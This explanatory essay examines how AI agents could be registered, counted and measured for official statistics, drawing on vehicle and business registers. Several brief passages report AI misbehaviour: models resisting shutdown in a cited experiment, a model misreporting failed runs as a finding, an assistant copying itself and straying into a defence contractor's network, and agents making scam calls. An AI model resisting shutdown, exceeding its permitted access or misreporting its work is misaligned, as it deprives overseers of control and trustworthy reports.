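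A vehicle's basic entry contains nothing about its use. Two vans of the same model and year may have nearly identical entries even if a courier drives one 60,000 kilometres a year and the other stays parked behind a shop. Where the law requires regular roadworthiness tests, inspectors can note the odometer reading, and the difference between two readings gives the distance travelled. The readings don't show whether the van was carrying anything, so somebody has to ask the keeper.

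The American Vehicle Inventory and Use Survey covers trucks, including pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles, but not ordinary cars. The Census Bureau's *OMB Information Collection Request Vehicle Inventory and Use Survey* explains the 2021 design. The Bureau bought its sample from a commercial company that holds registration data on about 190 million trucks. The company removed duplicate identification numbers, vehicles outside the survey's scope and trucks with no address. It then sorted the trucks in each state into ten groups by body type, weight and whether they came from its commercial or personal database, and drew a random sample from each group, for a total of about 150,000 trucks.

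The Census Bureau then collected the data from the registered owners. An owner of a large fleet could fill in one questionnaire for several similar trucks. A deployer with dozens of near-identical agents would presumably want to do the same.

If the sample includes 300 of a state's 60,000 semi-trucks, each sampled truck represents 200. A semi-truck that drove 80,000 miles in the year would add 16 million miles to the state's estimated total. If only half of the owners reply, each reply represents 400 trucks, and the estimate becomes less reliable.

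Owners returned about 45 per cent of the questionnaires for the 2021 Vehicle Inventory and Use Survey (VIUS), nearly 68,000 of 150,000, even though answering was compulsory (Bureau of Transportation Statistics, *Differences Between the 2002 VIUS and 2021 VIUS*, 2026). The response rate was lower than in 2002. National figures for common vehicles were still precise, but for trucks that run on liquefied natural gas the standard error was more than half the size of the estimate.

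Besides distance, owners of larger trucks reported how many hours the engine ran, how much of that time the truck stood idling, and what share of its mileage it drove empty on the way back to base. All owners reported the average weight of a typical load. Mileage alone would greatly overstate the freight moved by a truck that covers 100,000 miles but returns empty from every delivery. An agent's running time or electricity use would have the same defect as a measure of its output.

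A register can continue for years without anyone collecting information on how the registered vehicles are used. The Census Bureau ran the truck survey every five years from 1963 to 2002, then stopped until 2021. States kept registering trucks during those 19 years, but there was no new survey of what the trucks did. Officials have also needed the survey to help count trucks by type, which a register should do by itself. In the 1990s many states did not report their numbers of light trucks and truck tractors separately, so the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) estimated them from sources such as this survey.

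### Vehicles that disappear

On paper, the European Union has a thorough procedure for recording that a vehicle has been scrapped. The last owner takes it to an authorised treatment facility, which issues a certificate of destruction and electronically notifies the authorities so that they can cancel the registration. The evidence therefore comes from a licensed business that has received the vehicle, which is much better than the owner's word.

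Many vehicles nevertheless leave without it. According to the Regulation, the whereabouts of a "very significant share" are unknown. Some of these "missing vehicles" may have gone to illegal dismantlers or left the EU as scrap, and others may have been disposed of lawfully but not properly reported. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023), which preceded the law, treated them as one of four main problems.

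Resource Media's *EU Council adopts regulation on vehicle circularity and end of life treatment* says around 3.5 million vehicles a year leave the roads without formal deregistration. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *End-Of-Life Vehicles* says about four million cars a year are deregistered with no information that they were scrapped at an authorised facility or exported. The difference in wording matters more than the difference in numbers, because a register overstates the stock of vehicles if a vehicle has gone but its registration remains. If the owner has cancelled the registration, the stock figure may be right and only the vehicle's fate is unknown. The Regulation's definition covers both situations.

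The EU has 285.6 million motor vehicles, according to The Brussels Times' *EU backs stricter rules for car recycling, impacting manufacturers and exports* (2026), and roughly 6.5 million of them reach the end of their lives each year. The 3.5 million vehicles that go missing each year are only about 1.2 per cent of the total, but they equal more than half the number that reach the end of their lives. If each year's missing vehicles stayed on the registers for ten years, they would make up about one entry in eight.

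The new law should help by requiring countries to recognise each other's certificates and to tell the country of registration when a facility has destroyed one of its vehicles. Businesses that sell a used vehicle will also have to show that it is not scrap, but most private sellers will be exempt. The rules start to apply only in 2028, so it is too early to know how many vehicles they will stop from going missing.

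The law also sets binding criteria for when a vehicle has reached the end of its life, because officials have found this difficult to judge, especially when a vehicle crosses a border. A car that has stood in a garage for three years without a gearbox might be scrap or awaiting repair. It is even harder to judge when an agent has reached the end of its life. If an insurer switches off its claims agent but keeps the settings and instructions, it can restart the agent the next morning. There is also no equivalent of a scrapyard to confirm an agent's disposal. A cloud company could certify that the agent had stopped running on its servers, but it could not rule out a copy on someone else's.

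### Firms, vehicles and agents compared

The entries for agents in this table describe what a register would have to work with, since none exists yet for statistical purposes.

| | Firm | Vehicle | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Company, tax or employer number; may change after a merger or reorganisation | Number marked by the manufacturer, plus a number plate | No common one; a register would have to issue it |
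| Cost of creating one | Often a small fee and some paperwork | Usually thousands of dollars or more | Some set-up work for a new deployment; almost nothing for another copy |
| Lifespan | Often years, though about half of new firms close within five | Usually more than ten years | Seconds to months for a running copy; possibly years for a deployment |
| Responsible person | Owner or directors | Registered keeper | Probably the deployer, if the rules say so |
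| Evidence of termination | Deregistration, or a long silence in tax and payroll records | Certificate of destruction or export papers, often missing | Deployer's statement or a provider's logs; restarting is easy |
| Source of output data | Business surveys and tax accounts | Odometer readings and surveys of owners | Records split between deployer and provider |

Firms are a closer precedent than vehicles for counting agents. Like agents, firms can merge, split, change their names and exist on paper while doing nothing, and statisticians have rules for handling each case. But most firms must deal with a tax office, a bank or employees, so they leave records with others who have no interest in hiding them. An agent that reconciles invoices inside one company may leave no record outside it except a charge on a computing bill.

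The vehicle comparison is useful mainly because the law gives each vehicle a keeper, a person who must fill in its forms, and DEAI needs to do the same for agents. The comparison fails because agents are much easier to create than vehicles. The number of vans is a reasonable guide to the size of a delivery business because firms don't buy hundreds of vans for one busy morning and then scrap them. An insurer can create 400 copies of an agent for a morning and then delete them, so the number of copies would be a poor measure of how much work they did.

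To find out what firms produce or trucks carry, officials draw a sample from the register and ask detailed questions. Neither precedent supports DEAI's plan to use the register itself to collect regular reports on every agent's output. A register of agents could instead be used for sampling. Every deployer above the threshold would file a short entry with its name, the agent's identifier and the agent's start and stop dates, and a statistical office would ask perhaps one deployer in twenty about the work done.

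In 2015 BLS estimated that adding 85,000 employer accounts to its payroll survey would cost $16m a year, or nearly $190 per account, for a few questions about jobs, pay and hours. Questions about an agent's output would be harder to answer, because employers know what a job is but there is no agreed unit for an agent's work.

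## What would count as one agent?

Someone has to tell deployers what counts as one agent before they can report on their agents. People are easy to count because each has one body and one date of birth, but an agent can copy itself, hand part of a job to other agents, merge its results with theirs and shut down a minute later. Reznikova and colleagues give no rule for deciding where one agent ends and another begins.

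*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something among these AIs has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist. The assistant and its copies might be one agent, since they started out identical, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

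Swarms are only one reason agents are hard to count. Agents built on different companies' models can work together closely enough to look like one agent. An agent that runs for years may end up with a new model, new instructions and new memories, and it is then unclear whether it is still the same agent. A copy may include only the model, the model and its instructions, or the whole conversation so far as well. When two copies diverge, it is unclear which is the original. Arbel and colleagues want to tell agents apart by their goals, but observers mostly have to guess goals from behaviour, and agents with different goals can behave alike.

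### One, three, forty or nine thousand

Suppose a large insurer rents one model and sets it up as three assistants, one to settle claims, one to answer customers' questions and one to check files for fraud. At the busiest time of day, 40 instances are running. Together the assistants handle 9,000 sessions a day, where a session is one conversation or one file, from start to finish.

The insurer has 1, 3, 40 or 9,000 agents, depending on the rule. The last column of the table shows what the register would record under each rule on the day the provider replaced the model with a newer version.

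| Unit | Insurer's count | Effect of a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | One death and one birth |
| Configured agent | 3 | Nothing, or three deaths and three births if the model counts as part of the agent |
| Deployment | 3 | Nothing |
| Instance | 40 at peak | Up to 40 deaths and 40 births, as the copies restart |
| Session | 9,000 a day | Perhaps a few dozen extra, if open sessions switch models halfway |
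| Responsible firm | 1 | Nothing |

A list of models would be short and easy to keep, but it would show almost nothing about their use. If 500 insurers rented the same model, the national count would still be one. It would rise to two if the provider began sending easy questions to a cheaper model, even though the insurers' work had not changed.

A configured agent is a model together with its own instructions, tools and memory. For example, *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, gives each agent a memory that carries over between sessions and a stored file with its role, style and constraints, which stays the same for as long as the agent runs. Several such agents can run inside one program, so someone counting running programs might count one agent where the owner had set up five.

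For this insurer, each assistant is both one configured agent and one deployment, but the two counts can differ. If engineers split the claims assistant into four agents, one each to read documents, estimate damage, make payments and write to customers, the insurer would have six configured agents. It would still have three deployments, because it would use agents for the same three jobs. Configured agents are also easy to copy from a template. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), which examines an open blockchain registry of agents, gives its results per distinct description as well as per agent, because tens of thousands of registered agents reuse a few templates.

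The number of instances mostly depends on how the system is engineered. If the provider fitted more sessions onto each copy, the insurer might need 25 instances instead of 40 for the same work. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare candidate units for a different purpose, to work out what, if anything, in a language model might be a mind. They point out that successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip may serve many conversations at once.

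Counting each session as one agent has philosophical support. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a person talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. By that standard, a register would log 9,000 births and 9,000 deaths a day from the insurer alone, or about 3.3 million of each a year. The figure of 9,000 isn't a population in the usual sense, because it counts every entity that existed at some point during the day. If a session lasts eight minutes on average, only about 50 are open at any one time. The number of births would just be the number of sessions, which the insurer could report as a total without registering any of them.

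### When the provider updates the model

Model updates are the best test of these units, because providers make them often and deployers may have little control over the timing. Suppose the 500 insurers have three assistants each and officials treat the model as part of the agent. When the provider updates the model, the register would record 1,500 deaths and 1,500 births, so a chart of new agents would largely follow the provider's release dates.

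Counting sessions can also give different totals if the model changes during a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin describe two ways to treat such a conversation. Chalmers favours treating it as a single entity, because the second model takes over the first one's context. Of the two, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the view that each model's part is a separate entity. On that view, the 50 sessions open at the moment of the update would count as 100.

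Statisticians would still want to know about a major update. A new model might let the claims assistant settle injury claims as well as car damage, and its output might double. The register could record the model's version and the date of the change in the assistant's existing entry. Similarly, when a factory replaces its machines, statisticians record the investment and keep the factory's number.

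### Identifiers for single sessions

People tend to choose a unit that suits their purpose. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, want to help people investigate incidents, assign liability and shut down malfunctioning systems, so they attach identifiers to a very small unit, which they call an instance. It is close to what the insurer would call a session, with one user and one history of interaction.

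Separate identifiers for each session are useful because two sessions with the same assistant can go very differently, for instance if a customer gives it strange instructions or an attacker hijacks it. An investigator could not tell from an identifier for the whole assistant which session had gone wrong. In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, somebody tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it creates sub-agents on several companies' systems to make them. The phone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the record of the call. Since each identifier links back to the agent that created the sub-agent, the police can trace the calls to the person behind them. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also be able to do this through internet addresses, but more slowly.

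The identifier would have two parts, one for the system (the model and the software around it) and one for the session. A saved conversation would keep its identifier when reopened. If a user asked for a second version of an answer and then continued from both versions, there would be two sessions, each with its own identifier and a link to the original. A change of model would change the system part. The company running the system could not detect every continued conversation, because a user could paste an old conversation into a new one.

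The system part of the identifier would be the most useful for a register of agents. If the insurer's three assistants counted as three systems, statisticians could ignore the rest and count three agents. If the system part referred to the provider's general service, all 500 insurers would share it. Either way, the numbers would change with every new model.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) instead gives the identifier to the agent itself, which has one global identity across the fields it works in. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports from a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, that standards work has not always distinguished clearly between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Flanagan adds that liability, security and better service may each require different information about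 an agent, and that some purposes may not require identifying it at all.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem in two. The first part, thin identity, ties every action of an AI system to a human principal, meaning a person in a position to control the system. They compare this to the rules that make banks find out who their customers are. If the claims assistant pays $4,000 to the wrong person, thin identity allows the payment to be traced to the insurer and to whoever was in charge there, without anyone knowing how many agents the insurer has.

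Thick identity tells agents apart by sorting them into lasting units with stable and coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need this because people cannot check every decision an agent makes. They want the law to deter agents directly, for example by taking away money or computing power that an agent needs for its goals. Such a penalty works only if it falls on the right target. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. Punishing Anna will not deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about her. But if both twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to treat them as one and punish both.

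The insurer's 40 instances raise the same question. Switching off one instance matters little to them if they all share one goal, because the other 39 carry on, but it matters much more if each is concerned only with its own case. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being shut down, and resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. The evidence is weak, since this information may just have made the shutdown sound more serious.

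There may be no lasting agent to count. Beckmann and Butlin discuss the philosopher Jonathan Birch's argument that the persisting conversation partner is an illusion, since so little connects one step of a model's computation to the next. They disagree, because a model carries far more information from step to step than the written transcript contains. But they accept that there may be no single correct way to decide what counts as one individual among these systems.

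Arbel and colleagues propose a scheme that does not require settling what counts as one agent. Agents would act through a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI, which would sign each action with a digital token. A bank that received a payment order would check that the token was valid and covered the amount. It would not need to know whether Monday's and Tuesday's orders came from the same agent. They note that an ordinary corporation also remains one entity even if every part of it is replaced. They hope these companies would develop coherent goals over time, because an AI manager that shared control with agents pursuing other aims would risk losing the company's resources.

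If lawyers don't need a theory of what an agent is, statisticians don't either. They already count enterprises without asking whether each one has coherent goals. Thin identity is closer to what they need, but it isn't enough to count agents. It would give them a list of responsible firms, most of which are already on the business register.

### A unit for statistics

Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, argue that much of the writing on large language models assumes an answer to what counts as one without a framework for counting them. They propose four levels of analysis, partly by analogy with software. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) take a similarly practical approach to whether AI systems could be persons, and reject the search for a single essential definition of personhood. Statistical offices have long used practical definitions too.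 The European definition of an enterprise is a convention that lets different people counting the same firms get the same number.

A convention for agents would have to work with DEAI's productivity threshold, because a government could set a sensible threshold and still end up with an empty register if it chose the wrong unit. Suppose the threshold is 10 cFTE, and the insurer's claims assistant does the work of 100 people, the customer assistant 52 and the fraud assistant 8. That makes 160 cFTE in all, or about six minutes of a skilled person's time per session. If the unit is the firm, the register would cover all 160 cFTE. If the unit is the deployment, it would cover 152 and miss the fraud assistant. If the unit is the instance, and between 20 and 40 instances are running at any time, each does the equivalent of 4 to 8 cFTE, so the register would cover none of the work. It would also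 cover none if the unit is the session.

The best unit to count seems to be the deployment under one responsible firm. Roughly, one firm using AI agents for one job would count as one deployment, however many models, sub-agents and copies were involved. If an insurer used agents to handle claims, the count would not change when the provider updated the model or a storm brought in ten times as many claims. Each deployment would belong to a firm that already has a number on the business register, so statisticians could compare its work with the firm's sales and wages. Somebody at the insurer must also have decided to use the agents and be paying for them, so there would be a person to fill in the form.

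It would be easier to decide when a deployment begins and ends than when a piece of software does. European offices apply a continuity test to enterprises, and a simpler version for agents could be whether the same firm still uses them for the same job. If the insurer switched to another company's model and rewrote all the instructions, the deployment would continue. A deployment could count as closed after, say, three months without use, so a claims agent shut down overnight would not count as new when it restarted.

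Registering deployments also raises fewer privacy problems. Flanagan worries that identifiers could let services link a person's dealings with each of them, and could reveal what that person was trying to do as well as which sites an agent visited. An entry for a claims assistant need not contain anything about the customers.

The largest drawback of counting deployments is that it hides scale. A village broker whose agent handles nine enquiries a day has one deployment for customer questions, and so does the insurer with its thousands of sessions. The national count could stay flat for years while the work done by agents grew tenfold. It might therefore be useful to record sessions and peak instances as measures of size, just as a business register records a firm's number of employees without listing them.

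It is also unclear how finely a firm should divide the jobs it gives to agents. One insurer might report customer service as a single deployment, while a rival with the same software might report motor, home and travel separately. A company that gives all 600 staff an assistant for general use has no obvious job to name. Officials could publish a fixed list of functions, such as claims, sales and accounts, and allow one deployment for each. That would make firms comparable, but the count would be little more than the number of firms that use agents for each function, which they could find out with an ordinary survey question.

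A count of deployments would not show how many depended on the same model. If all 500 insurers rented the same model and it began to misjudge water damage, 500 apparently separate claims assistants would make the same mistake at once. Recording each deployment's model in the register would reveal this shared dependence, if the insurers knew which model they were using.

Work that passes between firms could be counted twice. The claims assistant might send photographs of damaged cars to a garage network's agent, which would return repair estimates. If the garages' agent does 10 cFTE of work for the insurer, and the insurer includes that work in its own 100, the register will show 110 instead of the true total of 100. Statisticians avoid this problem for firms by measuring value added. To calculate an equivalent for agents, they would need to know how much work each deployment had passed to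 agents outside the firm.

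## Can an agent's productivity be reported?

A register of deployments also needs a measure of how much work each one does. Reznikova and colleagues would use the cFTE, which is a skilled worker's output in a year of about 2,000 hours "in a specific professional context". They would rate an AI system at 50 cFTE if it handled client requests as fast and as well as 50 operators, and a trading program at 200 if it did the analysis of 200 analysts.

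Reznikova and colleagues compare cFTE to horsepower, which James Watt introduced in the late eighteenth century to compare steam engines with horses. Conversely, a French engineer devised the calorie in the 1820s to calculate the fuel efficiency of steam engines, and German scientists later used it to measure human metabolism. Reznikova and colleagues stress that cFTE measures productivity and does not attribute human qualities to software. They call it imperfect and expect its limits to become apparent with use.

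Unlike horsepower, cFTE is not based on a fixed rate of work. Watt defined one horsepower as 33,000 pounds raised by one foot every minute, and engineers could apply it to an engine that pumped water or one that turned a mill. The figure stayed the same when farmers bred stronger horses. No single quantity measures both handling a customer's complaint and writing a market analysis, so cFTE needs a separate human benchmark for each kind of work, and those benchmarks change as people find faster ways to do their jobs.

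### From support tickets to cFTE

Reznikova and colleagues give no procedure for working out that a system equals 50 operators. The obvious one is to count the tasks whose results the firm accepts and divide by the number that one worker completes in a year. The agent energy profile (AEP), their measure of electricity use, follows from the result:

cFTE = accepted tasks per year ÷ tasks per skilled worker-year

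AEP = annual electricity use ÷ cFTE

A hypothetical furniture retailer's agent takes 120,000 support tickets a year, each a customer's request for help. A support worker handles 6,000 a year, or one every 20 minutes. The agent uses 30,000 kWh of electricity a year.

| Assumption | Accepted tickets | Tickets per worker-year | cFTE | AEP (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ticket counts | 120,000 | 6,000 | 20 | 1,500 |
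| A quarter go back to staff | 90,000 | 6,000 | 15 | 2,000 |
| A quarter go back, and the comparison worker has AI help | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9 | 3,333 |

If a quarter of the tickets go back to staff, the agent's true output is the same whichever row the retailer reports. With a threshold of 10 cFTE, the retailer would have to register the agent if it reported 20 or 15 cFTE, but not if it reported 9. Counting every ticket, including those that staff had to finish, also makes the agent appear to need a quarter less electricity per cFTE than counting only the tickets it finished.

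The 30,000 kWh figure is uncertain too. Reznikova and colleagues note that training a model takes much more energy than running it, but they don't say whether an agent's profile should include a share of the training energy. Adding 15,000 kWh for training would raise AEP from 2,000 to 3,000 kWh at 15 cFTE.

They also want to compare AEP with the resources that sustain a human worker. Someone who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day takes in about 1,000 kWh a year, less than the agent uses per cFTE in any row of the table. But people eat whether or not they have a job, and growing and transporting food can take several times the energy in the food. The comparison could favour either side, depending on what it includes.

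### Which worker to compare with

The definition of cFTE does not specify whether the skilled worker has AI tools. An unaided worker is the natural baseline for measuring how much human effort an agent could supply. But if most support staff already use AI, nobody will have recent figures for unaided work, and firms will probably compare agents with their current, AI-assisted staff instead.

A baseline of AI-assisted work could change very quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular use). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If a new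 model sped up support workers as much, the baseline would rise from 10,000 tickets to 18,000, and the retailer's agent would fall from 9 cFTE to 5 while settling the same number of tickets. The pilot was a small test of one programming task, so the figure may not carry over to support work. Both groups had AI, so the pilot also can't provide an unaided baseline.

Even if the workers in the comparison don't use AI, the number depends on how productive they are, so a firm with less productive staff would report a higher number for the same agent. A retailer whose staff handle only 4,000 tickets a year, for example, could report the agent at 22.5 cFTE.

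To remove the effect of price changes when they compare output in different years, statisticians normally value it at the prices of one base year, which they update from time to time. A statistical office could likewise fix the baseline at 6,000 tickets for five years, then calculate one year on both the old and new baselines to link the series. The agent's cFTE would then rise only if it settled more tickets. By the fifth year, though, 15 cFTE might be a poor guide to how many people the retailer would need to replace the agent.

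Many jobs do not come in countable tasks, so firms would have to rely on somebody's judgement. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, gives an unusually careful example. Furman used to run the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president and had about 35 staff, and believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of the work it did. Taken literally, that puts the AI at up to 25 cFTE, but the figure could be much lower because the ten would do only most of the work. Many of Furman's former colleagues also reacted badly to an earlier version of the claim. Two managers filling in a form about the same office could easily differ by ten cFTE or more.

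### Delivery dates and damaged sofas

The simple formula applies the same average time to every ticket, but an agent will probably settle the easy ones and return the hard ones. Of the retailer's 120,000 tickets, 90,000 might be questions about delivery dates, which take a person five minutes, and 30,000 might be disputes about damaged furniture, which take 65 minutes. The average is still 20 minutes. But if the agent answers all the delivery questions and returns all the disputes, it has done 7,500 hours of human work, or 3.75 cFTE instead of the 15 given by the formula.

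To allow for this, the retailer could weight each type of ticket by how long it takes a person:

cFTE = total of (accepted tasks of each type × worker hours per task) ÷ 2,000

This is much fairer, but the retailer would need to know how long each type takes. Its support software may record when staff opened and closed a ticket, but not how much of that time they spent on it.

Returned tickets also include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. A customer who gets a wrong answer may give up, and the system will record the ticket as settled. The retailer could ask experienced staff to check a random sample of settled tickets. If they checked 400 of the 90,000 and found that 80 per cent of the answers were right, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The agent's output would be 12 cFTE on the simple formula, give or take 0.6. That is accurate enough for most purposes,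 and checking 400 tickets might take one person two or three weeks.

Statistical offices have long adjusted output for quality, mostly using what buyers pay. When this year's laptop costs the same as last year's but has more memory, statisticians can use the prices of many laptops to estimate what buyers pay for extra memory. They then record a fall in the price of laptops and a rise in real output. A similar method might work where firms sell support by the ticket. If an outsourcing company charged $6 for a ticket settled by a person and $4 for one settled by an agent, and customers bought plenty of both, the gap would be a rough guide to the difference in quality.

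The furniture retailer's agent works inside the firm, so its answers have no price. State schools and hospitals are a closer precedent. Statisticians count what hospitals do and weight each activity by its cost, so that a heart operation counts for more than a check-up. The ONS also adjusts its public service productivity figures for results, such as exam grades and patients' survival. A register could weight tickets by worker hours and adjust for the share of problems solved. But health statisticians can draw on national records with common definitions, whereas one retailer may count an exchange of five emails as one ticket and another as five.

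Adding up cFTE across occupations is also a problem. The three examples in the proposal come to 280 cFTE, but that total counts a year of an operator's work the same as a year of an analyst's, which usually costs an employer much more. Economists measuring the labour that goes into production often weight different groups' hours by their pay, and a register could do the same. The total would then be an amount of money, and readers might mistakenly add it to GDP, which already includes what agents produce for the market.

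### Checking, shared work and new work

Agents also create work for people. If the retailer's staff spend two minutes checking each of the 90,000 accepted answers, that takes 3,000 hours a year. If they also spend five minutes on each of the 30,000 returned tickets reading what the agent told the customer, that adds 2,500 hours. The total is 2.75 worker-years, so the agent's net contribution is 12.25 cFTE instead of 15. Business statistics make a similar distinction between a firm's gross output and its value added. The proposal does not specify whether cFTE should be a gross or a net measure.

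Checking agents' work can take up a large share of people's time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that even non-technical employees at the company, which makes the Claude models, would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), adds that the share of work spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent. Anthropic uses agents far more than most firms do, so these figures may be more useful to other firms as a warning than as an estimate.

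When a person and an agent work on the same ticket, any division of the credit is a convention. A support worker who handles 6,000 tickets alone might handle 10,000 with an agent that drafts the replies. The retailer could credit the agent with the extra 4,000 tickets, which is 0.67 cFTE, or with all 10,000, since it drafted every reply, which is 1.67. But the agent sends nothing without the worker's approval, so it would have settled no tickets on its own. A register could avoid the problem by covering only agents that finish tasks by themselves, but it would miss a great deal of AI use.

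Agents also do things that firms would never have paid a person to do. Suppose the retailer has its agent write a summary of each of 100,000 phone calls. A person would need 12 minutes for each, so the summaries come to 10 cFTE and would have cost $500,000 at a salary of $50,000. Before it had the agent, the retailer did without summaries, presumably because they were worth much less than that. The agent may write them for a few thousand dollars. Their value to the retailer is somewhere between the two figures, but cFTE would count them as equal to ten people's work. Partly for this reason, cFTE cannot be used to count lost jobs.

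### Tests of agents against people

All these calculations assume that someone can tell when an agent's work is as good as a person's. Several groups have tried to make this comparison, and their results differ widely.

OpenAI's GDPval, described in Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), takes its tasks from the industries that contribute most to American GDP. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results from July 2026. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round. AA-Briefcase, the subject of The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*,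 places the relevant facts among thousands of emails, messages and transcripts. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers eleven specialised fields, including chip design and law.

| Test | Size | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, September 2025 | About 1,300 tasks in 44 occupations | Experts compare the work with a professional's, using detailed rubrics | "Approaching parity" |
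| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | 240 projects worth $144,000 | Human evaluators find the work at least as good as a professional's | 15.8% of projects |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Six models on tasks from Epoch's own work | The work meets the standard for an Epoch employee | No model met it on any task |
| AA-Briefcase, 2026 | 91 tasks | The work meets every criterion | 3% of tasks |
| GDPx, at launch in November 2026 | 206 tasks | Benchmark score | 12% |

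The oldest test has the most favourable result, although the other tests used newer and stronger models. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. GDPval's tasks are self-contained, and Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that they omit what happens between tasks, such as meetings and building trust with clients. In AA-Briefcase, a model has to find out what matters before it can start.

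The rule for accepting work matters just as much. If a report has to meet 20 criteria and an agent has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all 20 only 12 per cent of the time. For the same agent, one firm could report 90 per cent success by counting the criteria met, while another could report 12 per cent by counting only the reports that met them all. In practice, failures tend to cluster, which would narrow the gap, but on AA-Briefcase the model that passed the most criteria still produced flawless work on only 3 per cent of tasks.

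Epoch's results show why a firm should not calculate an agent's output by multiplying partial success by the number of tasks. In an earlier round of 11 tasks, the leading models met 65 per cent of the criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set its limits so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

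However, counting only accepted work can understate what agents contribute. If a report takes a person ten hours to write and repairing an agent's draft takes four, the agent has saved six hours, but the task counts as zero because the draft was not accepted. Whether an agent's work is acceptable can also change quickly. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

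The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring what cFTE requires, because it has both human hours and a verdict on each project. Professionals took an average of 28.9 hours per project, according to a Chinese news article, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The 240 projects therefore represent nearly 7,000 hours, or about 3.5 worker-years. The best model, Fable 5, succeeded on about 38 of them. If those 38 projects were of average length, the model did about 0.55 cFTE of acceptable work, whereas a firm that counted every project the agent delivered would have reported 3.5 cFTE.

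The Center for AI Safety tried having another AI decide what to accept, which would be cheaper, but the automated judge passed far too many projects by newer models. It passed 18.8 per cent of the projects by Opus 4.8, another Claude model, while human evaluators passed 8.3 per cent. On the same scale, those rates correspond to 0.65 and 0.29 cFTE. The judge usually ranked models in the right order, so a firm might use one to see whether its agent was improving. Hong found a related bias in Epoch's test, where models preferred their own output to better work by people.

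The Center for AI Safety also found that models did not do worse on projects that had taken people longer. A statistical office therefore could not estimate an agent's success rate from how long its tasks take people, at least for work this varied. It would have to check the results of each type of task.

None of these tests could give a statistical office a general conversion rate from agents to workers. Firms use agents where they work well, so the retailer's agent may settle three-quarters of its tickets even though the best model fails at most freelance projects. The tests also cover different parts of the economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP, because they expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few valuable fields. Focusing on those fields is a reasonable way to track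 the best models, but national statistics also have to cover government and real estate, which GDPx deliberately leaves out.

Figures from inside firms may be more relevant. Anthropic's engineers now submit about five times as many code changes each as in December 2025, according to the Korean summary. It says that Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not and found that adopters' code output rose sharply. Engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's, which suggests that its quality was similar. But the engineers were not randomly assigned to use agents, so adopters' output might have risen anyway. Also, five times as many code changes may not mean five times as much useful software.

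### What a firm could put on the form

The furniture retailer could take some figures straight from its records and would have to estimate the rest.

| Item | Where the retailer would find it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets taken and returned | Support software | Good, though firms define tickets differently |
| Spending on the agent | Invoices | Good |
| Tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes | Provider's bill | Good |
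| Electricity | Its own meter, or the provider if it rents the model | Good only for its own servers |
| Share of answers that were right | Checks on a random sample | Fair, with a known margin of error |
| Staff hours spent on checking | Time sheets or a staff survey | Rough |
| Tickets per unaided worker | Old records or other firms | Rough, and worse each year |
| cFTE and AEP | Calculation from the other items | Rough |

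Spending and token counts are easy to report but are poor measures of output. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI is falling 13-fold each year. At that rate, a retailer that paid $130,000 for its agent last year could buy the same service for $10,000 now. If it spent $50,000, it would be buying five times as much service even though its bill had fallen by more than 60 per cent. Token counts can also change for reasons unrelated to customers, for instance if a new model reasons at greater length before it answers the same question.

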